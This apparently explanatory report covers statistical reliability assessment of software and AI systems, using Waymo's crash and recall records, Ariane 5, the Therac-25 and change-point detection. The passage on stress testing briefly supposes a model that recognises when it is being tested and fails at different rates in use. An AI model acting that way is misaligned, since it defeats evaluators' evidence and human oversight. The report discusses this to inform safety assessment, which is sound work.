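Here θ is the prior confidence that the goal is met, ε is the death rate set as the goal and p is the human death rate. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If an assessor starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the evidence from driving has to roughly double those odds. If the assessor starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, it has to multiply them by 171.

| Prior confidence in the engineering goal | Miles needed without a death |
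|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost the same mileage as in the RAND calculation, while one who starts at 95% needs none.

This prior will never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how far the cars drive. The assessor has given no reason to think the cars are better than the goal, so in the worst case they are exactly that good. Bishop and colleagues found the same limit in their version and suggested getting past it by giving some probability, however small, to the system having no faults at all. A long enough clean record will then make that possibility dominate. Assigning such a probability might be reasonable for a very simple program that its developers have formally verified.

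A failure greatly increases the mileage required. With 90% prior confidence, one death would raise it in the example from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. This is because the assessor never said how much safer than the goal the cars might be. After a death, the worst case is that cars meeting the goal are almost perfect, with one death per 10^15 miles (the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow). A death would then be overwhelming evidence that these cars do not meet the goal. An assessor who could defend a higher minimum rate would need fewer miles.

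Winkler and colleagues object more generally that a worst-case figure for one risk can understate another. In their example, a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, and her parents needed to know how likely it was that she had the disorder. Using the rule of three as a "cautious" upper bound on the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of 1.8%, while using the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound understated the risk that she had the disorder. Bishop and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that a prior that is pessimistic about the next demand may not be pessimistic about the next thousand, so the assessor has to find a new worst case for each question. Later versions of their method do this for systems that replace older ones and for staged rollouts.

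### Where could a strong prior come from?

In the self-driving example, the prior replaces most of the driving that the RAND calculation requires. Starting out 90% confident that the car meets the engineering goal reduces the distance needed by about 200 million miles. But the goal is a much stronger claim than the one the company wants to prove, and establishing it with 90% confidence from driving alone would take about 21 billion miles without a death. The assessor therefore needs very good evidence from something other than driving to justify the prior.

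For conventional software, that evidence usually includes verification of the design. Developers of machine-learned systems cannot yet verify their designs in this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and automated testing as partial substitutes, but they rely mainly on separate safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. One such subsystem might only bring the car safely to a stop, making it simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary methods.

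A subsystem like this would justify a strong prior only if it could prevent nearly all fatal accidents by itself. How often it succeeds also depends on the situations the machine-learned driver puts it in, and those can change whenever the company updates the driver. Zhao and colleagues describe justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem.

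## What have the records of self-driving cars shown?

Self-driving cars have a better record of exposure than any other AI system. Companies log every mile, California requires them to report what happens on test drives, and federal rules require them to report crashes. Studies of test drives, which have a human at the wheel, mostly count disengagements. Now that some cars carry passengers with no driver, researchers can also compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

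### 528 disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, which can happen because the software hands back control or because the safety driver steps in. Zhao and colleagues studied 528 disengagements that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reported over 51 months of testing.

Waymo reported only monthly totals, but growth models require the distance between consecutive failures. So Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random along that month's miles, and repeated this to check how much the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one, which is the distance the car has a 50% chance of covering without another disengagement.

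Most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto's forecasts tended to be too optimistic and Littlewood-Verrall's too pessimistic, while Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together. Goel-Okumoto remained an optimistic outlier, and after the 400th disengagement its forecasts were less accurate than those of the four models with similar forecasts. The best estimate at the end of the record was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the rate were constant, that would mean an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles between disengagements.

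Zhao and colleagues warn that a history of accurate forecasts does not guarantee that the forecast will hold after the latest update. Even the first failure after the update might not show whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose the median distance between disengagements is 7,500 miles and an update triples the disengagement rate. The median falls to 2,500 miles, but about one gap in five was already that short before the update, so engineers would need several disengagements to detect the change. Observing five would take about 18,000 miles, whereas observing five deaths at three times the human death rate would take about 150 million miles.

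### Why fewer disengagements need not mean safer cars

A disengagement rate depends on both the car and its safety driver. Drivers differ, as discussed earlier, and Zhao and colleagues point out that better software can also make a driver a worse backup. Someone who rarely has to intervene may come to trust the car and pay less attention to the road.

Suppose that a car's old software gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and an alert driver takes over in time to prevent a crash in 99 of them, leaving one crash. The new software gets into only 25, but a less attentive driver prevents a crash in 23, leaving two crashes. Disengagements have fallen by about three quarters but crashes have doubled, so the test drives have become more dangerous even though the software has improved.

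Zhao and colleagues also worry that a company expecting the public to judge it by disengagements has a reason to improve that number instead of safety.

### Are disengagements falling?

Min and colleagues (2022) studied test records from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox for December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted several growth curves to the disengagements of individual cars, adjusting for mileage. According to Pan and colleagues, who reanalysed the same 479 disengagements by company and month, they found that reliability had improved at some of the companies.

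The table's last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from Pan and colleagues' estimates after they corrected for extra scatter in the monthly counts.

| Company | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
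| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's range is too wide to show whether the company was still improving. Over two years, it is compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the disengagement rate to a rise of nearly 30%.

The correction also leaves the scatter unexplained. Pan and colleagues suggest that it might come from clusters of bad months, or from changes in the fleet or its routes. If a company moves its tests to harder streets as its software improves, the disengagement rate may hardly change, which would hide the progress.

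### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

The strongest evidence for self-driving cars comes from driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published rates.

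| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes because when two human drivers collide, both have had a crash, and dividing one crash by the mileage of both would make humans look safer than they are. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

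Crash rates also vary widely within a city, so the researchers weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. After this adjustment, the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Finally, they scale up the injury benchmark because human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This correction is the easiest to question, since the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. But removing it would only lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. The other two outcomes have no such correction.

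The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports the company must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The reporting rules changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), but companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.

Some differences remain. The available mileage data do not separate day from night, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, though old cars don't seem to explain much of the gap. In a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

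Independent research also supports a reduction, though a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in four cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo now claims 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but that figure covers a different outcome and a later period, so both results could be right.

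The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up about half of their injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of these another driver may have hit the Waymo car from behind.

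### How much can the crash record settle?

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If the crashes are independent and the benchmark is accurate, the 95% range for the reduction is about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The range for serious crashes is wider because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo also counts a serious injury only once a police report confirms it, so a few late reports could change the figure noticeably.

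Waymo's record shows little sign that its injury rate is falling. An earlier Waymo release reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same figure at 220 million. The reduction in serious crashes has grown since a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, put it at 85%. But there have been so few serious crashes that this increase could easily be chance. Waymo's case therefore depends on a crash rate that has stayed low as its mileage has grown.

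These cumulative totals can also hide a recent change. Suppose a new software release has driven a tenth of all the miles and causes injury crashes at twice the usual rate. The overall rate would rise by only 10%, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 80%. Waymo pools its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. It relies on a separate safety review before deployment, rather than this comparison, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

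Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference, so it counts deaths only within the broader categories. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. At that rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's distance but would have one or none about 20% of the time, so a single death in Waymo's record would leave the comparison inconclusive.

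Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but they provide much less evidence about whether the cars would cause deaths that human drivers would not.

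### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NHTSA listed one such incident near Phoenix on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May.

These 13 incidents occurred on only three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same confusing road layout, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the rate than 13 independent ones would be.

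Waymo paused its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. When a company owns its fleet, a recall can mean only a software update. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

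On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV told KQED that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incidents had recurred despite the restrictions and corrections that followed those in May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

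Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand.

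None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because that comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes that cause injuries. Even if all 13 of the spring incidents had caused injuries and Waymo had included them, the reduction would have fallen only to 81%. If all 13 injuries had been serious, however, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 72%. The DMV was responding to the risk of a car driving at speed past road workers, and the injury record could not yet show how often that would injure someone.

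### Did the fixes work?

Failures around school buses also came back. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote that software updates were in place.

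NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing installation of the fix. The fix did not eliminate the failure, but it may have made it rarer. Almost a year had passed since the fix and the fleet was growing, so most of the incidents could have come after it even if the rate per mile had dropped. To find out whether the failure became rarer, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses before and after the fix.

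Waymo has also prevented some incidents by limiting where its cars go. In May 2026 it reported that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. While it developed a remedy, it updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. Restrictions like these can lower the incident rate immediately, but they don't make the cars better at handling floods.

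Potter reports that before reopening the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. More miles on city streets would not provide that proof, no matter how few injuries occurred.

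## What does an old system's record say about its replacement?

Waymo's crash record pools many software releases, so part of it comes from versions the company has since replaced. This problem is common with software because by the time a version has a long record, its developer often has a newer one that it believes is better. Below, A is the old version with the good record and B is its replacement.

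### Products of one development process

The usual statistical approach treats A and B as products of the same development process. Each product has its own unknown failure probability, which tends to be low if the developer is careful. The records of earlier products show how good the developer is, which gives the assessor a prior for the next product. Statisticians call this a two-stage Bayesian model, because the assessor is uncertain about both the process and each product. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) says that engineers have long made such arguments for mechanical equipment, but that such arguments are harder to make for software.

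*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) applies its model to a developer whose three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. In one version of the example, an assessor who starts with vague beliefs gives a fourth product a 6% chance of doing the same.

| What the assessor then learns | Chance that the fourth product handles its next 10 million demands |
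|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| The three earlier products each handled 10 million | 75% |
| The fourth product has itself handled 10 million | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

Longer records for the three earlier products would not help much, because each product is only one example of what the developer produces, however much is known about it. Littlewood and Wright conjectured that after n flawless products, the chance that the next one is also flawless approaches n/(n + 1) as the records get longer. That limit is 75% for three products and 90% for nine.

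The model also requires the products to be similar, meaning that an assessor who has not yet seen them in use has no opinion about which is more reliable. Their actual reliabilities can differ, but the assessor cannot start out believing that B is an improvement on A or suspecting that it is more dangerous.

### Equivalence rules

Some regulators use a simpler argument, which compares the new product with one already in use. In the United States, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk medical device can usually get clearance by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (the predicate). FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts this with premarket approval, the procedure for high-risk devices, in which the maker must demonstrate safety independently. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent"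 in safety to the previous one.

The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-critical electronics, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think there is a reasonable case that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still evidence.

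*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that if a predicate is unsafe, a device cleared as equivalent to it may be unsafe in the same way. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3% of devices cleared under the American 510(k) rule relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall. Devices whose predicates had been recalled were also more likely to be recalled themselves.

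Small doubts also accumulate, because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. If an assessor is 99% confident in each of ten successive comparisons that the new device is at least as safe as the one before, their confidence that the last device is at least as safe as the original could be as low as 90%.

The recall figures don't show whether the American rule works. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with premarket approval had a recall hazard 2.7 times that of devices cleared by comparison with an existing device. But premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and those devices might have been recalled more often under either procedure.

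### How a small doubt swamps a good record

Littlewood and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out what an assessor can conclude about a replacement system from the old system's record and a stated degree of confidence that the replacement is no worse.

Suppose the assessor knows that A's probability of failure on demand is exactly p, and has confidence c that B's is no higher. Nobody has tested B yet. If B is no worse than A, the worst possibility is that it is exactly as bad, with failure probability p. If B is worse than A, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so it might fail every time. B's expected failure probability, which is also the chance that it fails on its next demand, can therefore be as high as

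c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

The table shows this bound when A fails once in a million demands.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Highest expected failure probability for B |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9999% | 2 in a million |
| 100% | 1 in a million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A, the bound on B's failure probability is about 10,000 times A's failure probability. Almost all of the bound comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, and it would still be 1% if A never failed. Improving A's record therefore barely lowers the bound unless the assessor also has stronger grounds for believing that B is no worse.

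Uncertainty about A raises the bound. If the assessor is 99% confident that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 99% confident that B is no worse than A, the bound is about 2.1%, which is the sum of the two 1% doubts and the 0.1% failure rate.

### Why A's distribution is an optimistic prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues showed that when an assessor is certain that the replacement, B, is no worse than the old system, A, starting with the same beliefs about B as about A is cautious only until testing begins. If the assessor then updates those beliefs as B passes tests, they become too optimistic.

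For example, suppose that, given A's record, A is equally likely to fail once in a million demands or once in 1,000. B then passes 10,000 tests. A system that failed once in 1,000 demands would have only a 0.005% chance of passing them all. An assessor who started with the same odds for B would therefore almost rule out the higher rate and expect about one failure in a million demands.

But B can be better than A and still be bad. If A fails once in 1,000 demands, B might fail once in 7,800. B would then have a 28% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, much higher than A's chance. The assessor can't rule out such a failure rate, and in the worst case B's expected failure probability is about 29 in a million.

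The gap is smaller when beliefs about A are spread smoothly over many failure rates. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, A's average failure probability is about one in 1,000 and B passes 100,000 tests. The worst case is about 26 failures per million demands, compared with about 9 when A's distribution is used as the prior.

### Testing B

A's record is almost useless for assessing an untested B, but it becomes valuable once B has passed some tests. The next table is for the same assessor as before, who knows that A fails once in a million demands and is 99% confident that B is no worse.

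| Tests of B without a failure | Highest expected failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,001 |
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

The bound falls quickly because even a few successes rule out the worst versions of B. After 10,000 tests, an assessor with a flat prior and no knowledge of A would still expect about 100 failures per million demands. A's record reduces that figure to 1.4.

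However many tests B passes, the bound never falls below A's failure rate of one in a million, just as the engineering goal limited what the self-driving company could claim. Littlewood and colleagues got past this limit in a similar way, by giving some probability to A being much better than its record proves, or even free of faults. In one scenario, the assessor is 99% confident that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that B is no worse. After 10,000 tests, the bound for B is about 1,000 failures per million. If the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of having no faults, the bound drops to 37 per million.

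These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Ten thousand slight variations on one prompt would be much weaker evidence than 10,000 unrelated prompts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in a conservative bound.

### Old city, new city

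Salako and colleagues extended the method to cases where the surroundings change instead of the system. They also asked how confident an assessor can be that B's failure probability is within a required limit, rather than what its expected value is.

Their main example reuses the self-driving company from Zhao and colleagues' calculation. They round the human death rate to one per 100 million miles and the engineering goal to one per 10 billion. The company has tested its car in one city and wants to use it in another, where it needs 95% confidence that the car will be at least as safe as a human driver. It starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal in each city and 95% confident that the car will be at least as safe in the new city as in the old one. The distances below follow from their formula.

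| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| None | 75 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A record of 460 million miles in the old city reduces the driving needed in the new one by more than three quarters, but only if the company has strong grounds for thinking that the new city is no more dangerous. If the company were only 80% confident of that, it would need at least 87 million miles in the new city, no matter how far the car had driven in the old one.

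Strangely, the table also shows that beyond about 460 million miles, a longer clean record in the old city makes the company's task harder.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

This happens because the worst-case prior includes the odd possibility that the car is almost perfectly safe in the old city but just dangerous enough in the new one to miss the requirement. The longer the car goes without a death in the old city, the more likely it is to be almost perfectly safe there, so this possibility becomes more probable.

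Salako and colleagues argue that nothing the assessor has said rules out this worst case, though they expect readers to object that nobody believes it. If the worst case seems absurd, the assessor may have left out relevant evidence or made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities. But it may also be an extreme version of something plausible, in which case the assessor has no right to dismiss it for being inconvenient.

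The 1% bound in the 2020 paper is open to a similar objection, because it allows for B failing every time and no developer would release such a system. An assessor can lower the bound by limiting how bad B could be. Suppose the assessor is certain that B, even if worse than A, fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. With 99% confidence that B is no worse, the bound then drops from 1% to about 11 in a million. That is far more reasonable, but it is still about 11 times A's failure rate, and the assessor must justify the limit of one in 1,000.

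Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds may be too conservative to use directly in a safety case, but suggest using them to check more optimistic arguments. For example, if a developer cites only A's record to argue that B fails no more than twice in a million demands, the developer needs 99.9999% confidence that B is no worse than A. Reviewers can then ask where that confidence comes from. This seems the best use of the result, because the 1% is a poor estimate of how often a real B would fail.

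### When B is a more capable AI model

Littlewood and colleagues considered a replacement that does the same job in the same surroundings, such as a new protection system for an existing reactor. But people usually give a more capable AI model harder jobs. If the old model could not perform a task at all, it probably did little harm by trying, so the new one can't be much safer on that task but could be much more harmful.

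Suppose A caused one serious incident per million tasks, and the developer is 99% confident that B is no worse on the tasks A could do. Suppose also that 5% of B's work is new tasks, which A could not do. B completes 10,000 representative test tasks, about 500 of them new, without a serious incident. A's record and B's tests together limit the expected harm from the old tasks to about 1.3 incidents per million tasks overall. The only evidence about the new tasks is the 500 tests, and an assessor with a flat prior would expect the new tasks to add about 100 incidents per million tasks overall. That estimate is too pessimistic if B's behaviour on old tasks is a good guide to its behaviour on new ones, but the assessor can't tell from A's record whether it is.

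The odd possibility in the self-driving example is more plausible here. A may have an excellent record because it was not capable enough to do serious damage, and a more capable B would not have that limitation. Anyone making a continuity argument, as Anthropic does for its models, has to give another reason for A's good record and show that this reason still applies to B.

The European Union's equivalence rule for AI models largely avoids this problem by excluding more capable successors. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, a developer can skip the independent external evaluation for a particular risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to that risk. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen, or know of any difference between the models that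 would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker explains that the rule is meant for cases like Anthropic's model families, where a developer that has shown its largest model to be safe has little extra to do for the smaller ones.

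### What could support high confidence in B?

For a more capable model, the developer needs direct evidence that B is no worse than A. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds, and among the best is evidence from a design in which B consists of A plus an independent safety monitor. B then fails only on inputs where A would also have failed, unless the monitor introduces a new fault. An AI developer could make this argument after adding a check on an existing model's actions, but not for a newly trained model, which may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

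Past upgrades can also provide evidence, if the developer knows how often they made things worse. Programmers' bug fixes help more often than they do damage, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value of c for such fixes. To reach 99% by the rule for track records given earlier, (n + 1)/(n + 2), a developer would need 98 comparable upgrades, none of which had made the system less safe. That is probably more major upgrades than any AI developer has made, and if failures are rare, it would be difficult to tell whether each upgrade had made them more common.

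Stress testing is more practical. If testers know which types of task cause the most failures, they can give B a higher proportion of those tasks than it will meet in use. Its failure rate in use should then be no higher than its rate in testing. But this only works if B is as likely to fail on a given type of task in testing as it is in use, which may not be true of a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

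## What happens when the use or the surroundings of a system change?

An unaltered system can still become less reliable if people use it differently. For example, Waymo's low injury rate on city streets did not reflect how its cars behaved at closed freeway lanes. A regime change is any change in a system, its use or its surroundings after which past incident rates no longer describe the system.

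### One assistant, two kinds of work

If one kind of use, i, makes up a share wᵢ of a system's operational profile and causes incidents at rate λᵢ, then

overall rate = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + …

The mix of tasks a system performs depends on its users, so a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular use. Suppose an AI assistant answers questions about a company's databases and occasionally edits them. It causes one incident per million questions and 1,000 per million edits, and both rates stay constant.

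| | Questions | Edits | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Second year | 50% | 50% | about 500 |

The overall rate rises 250-fold because the staff have started to trust the assistant with edits.

The company could have predicted this if it had recorded the two kinds of task separately. About 10,000 of the first year's 10 million tasks would be edits, with about 10 incidents among them. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 480 to 1,840 incidents per million edits, which implies roughly 240 to 920 per million tasks in the second year. The combined record of 20 incidents in 10 million tasks gives a narrower interval of 1.2 to 3.1 per million, but even its upper end is too low for the second year by a factor of more than 150.

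Testing and repair can make the problem worse. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, explains that testers who imitate expected use test the most heavily used parts most thoroughly, so faults remain in the parts people seldom use. If people then start using those parts more, the old reliability estimate will probably be too optimistic.

Wohlin proposes recalculating the failure rate before the use changes. Developers estimate how many faults remain in each part of the program and how likely each one is to cause a failure when someone uses that part. They then simulate the new use. In his invented example, a system had an estimated 15 faults. Testing under the expected use removed seven, and the system met its requirement of 50 time units between failures. Under the new use, the first six simulated failures came after gaps of 1 to 30 time units, so the system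 needed more testing.

Wohlin acknowledged that only practical trials would show whether the method gives the right answer. The method also assumes that the kinds of use stay the same and only their shares change, so it can't account for a new kind of use.

### Code that had worked on Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 met such conditions on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, and broke up about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where they had worked well.

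Part of this software aligned the unit's instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this function, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

One step in the function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed.

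The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. Its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

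This failure could not happen on Ariane 4's trajectory and was practically certain on Ariane 5's. Another thousand successful Ariane 4 flights would not have reduced the risk on Ariane 5. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four but not the other three, including the one that caused this failure, because they reasoned that those were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

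A ground test would have cost little by comparison. According to the Inquiry Board, running one with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full flight simulations used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the engineers considered it already qualified.

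### The interlocks on the Therac-20

A change in a system's surroundings can also remove something that had been preventing harm. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Hospitals installed only eleven, but between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no one officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

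The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep its beam safe. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, relied more on software and did not duplicate all of the hardware protection. It also reused some of the older machines' software. One of the errors behind the overdoses was also in the Therac-20, where the interlocks had prevented any injury and nobody had recognised the error.

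The Therac-20's injury record reflected its software and interlocks working together. Leveson and Turner wrote that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Counting how often the interlocks had stopped the Therac-20 might have been a better guide to the new machine's safety than counting injuries.

AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining why. When a clinic reported a possible overdose in early 1986, AECL replied that this was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, even though it had modified a switch after an accident in Ontario the previous summer.

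People who approve an AI system's actions can play the same part as the interlocks. Suppose an assistant proposes a harmful command in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the person approving its commands stops 99 of every 100 harmful ones. The incident rate is then one per million tasks. If the company later lets the assistant run commands without approval, the rate will rise to one in 10,000, even though the model is the same.

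### How soon would the jump show?

A change-point is the moment when a failure process changes, and a change-point model fits one pattern of failures before that moment and another after it. In *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, Inoue and Yamada fitted such a model to a software test that found 39 faults in 21 days. On day 17, the project had changed its tester and added staff. They estimated that the time between faults then fell to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. More people were looking for faults, so the drop is not evidence that the software had become worse.

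Inoue and Yamada knew the date of the change from the project's history. An analyst who does not know it can try each possible date and calculate how much better two rates explain the record than one. If there have been k incidents in the n tasks since the supposed change, the likelihood ratio in favour of a change from rate λ₀ to rate λ₁ is

(λ₁/λ₀)^k × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)n)

If the incident rate jumps from one in a million tasks to one in 10,000, a single incident in 10,000 tasks is 37 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one, and two incidents in 20,000 tasks are about 1,400 times as likely. The threshold for an alarm has to be higher when the date of the change is unknown, because anyone who searches through enough dates will eventually find a cluster of incidents that gives a high ratio by chance.

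In the example of the unsupervised assistant, the first incident following the jump comes after 10,000 tasks on average, with a 5% chance that it takes more than 30,000. A single incident could also occur at the old rate, so suppose the company sounds an alarm only when two incidents occur within 20,000 tasks of each other. It would then detect the jump after about 22,000 tasks on average, and at the old rate it would get a false alarm only about once in 50 million tasks.

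Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the rate had only doubled, to two per million, the company would need about 10 million tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing, even if it knew when to start counting and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm.

An assistant that handles a million tasks a day gets through 22,000 in about half an hour. If a typical incident is a lost file that someone can restore, half an hour is soon enough. But if the company then takes a day to respond, the assistant will cause about 100 more incidents. And if the first incident is a catastrophe, monitoring incidents gives no warning of it.

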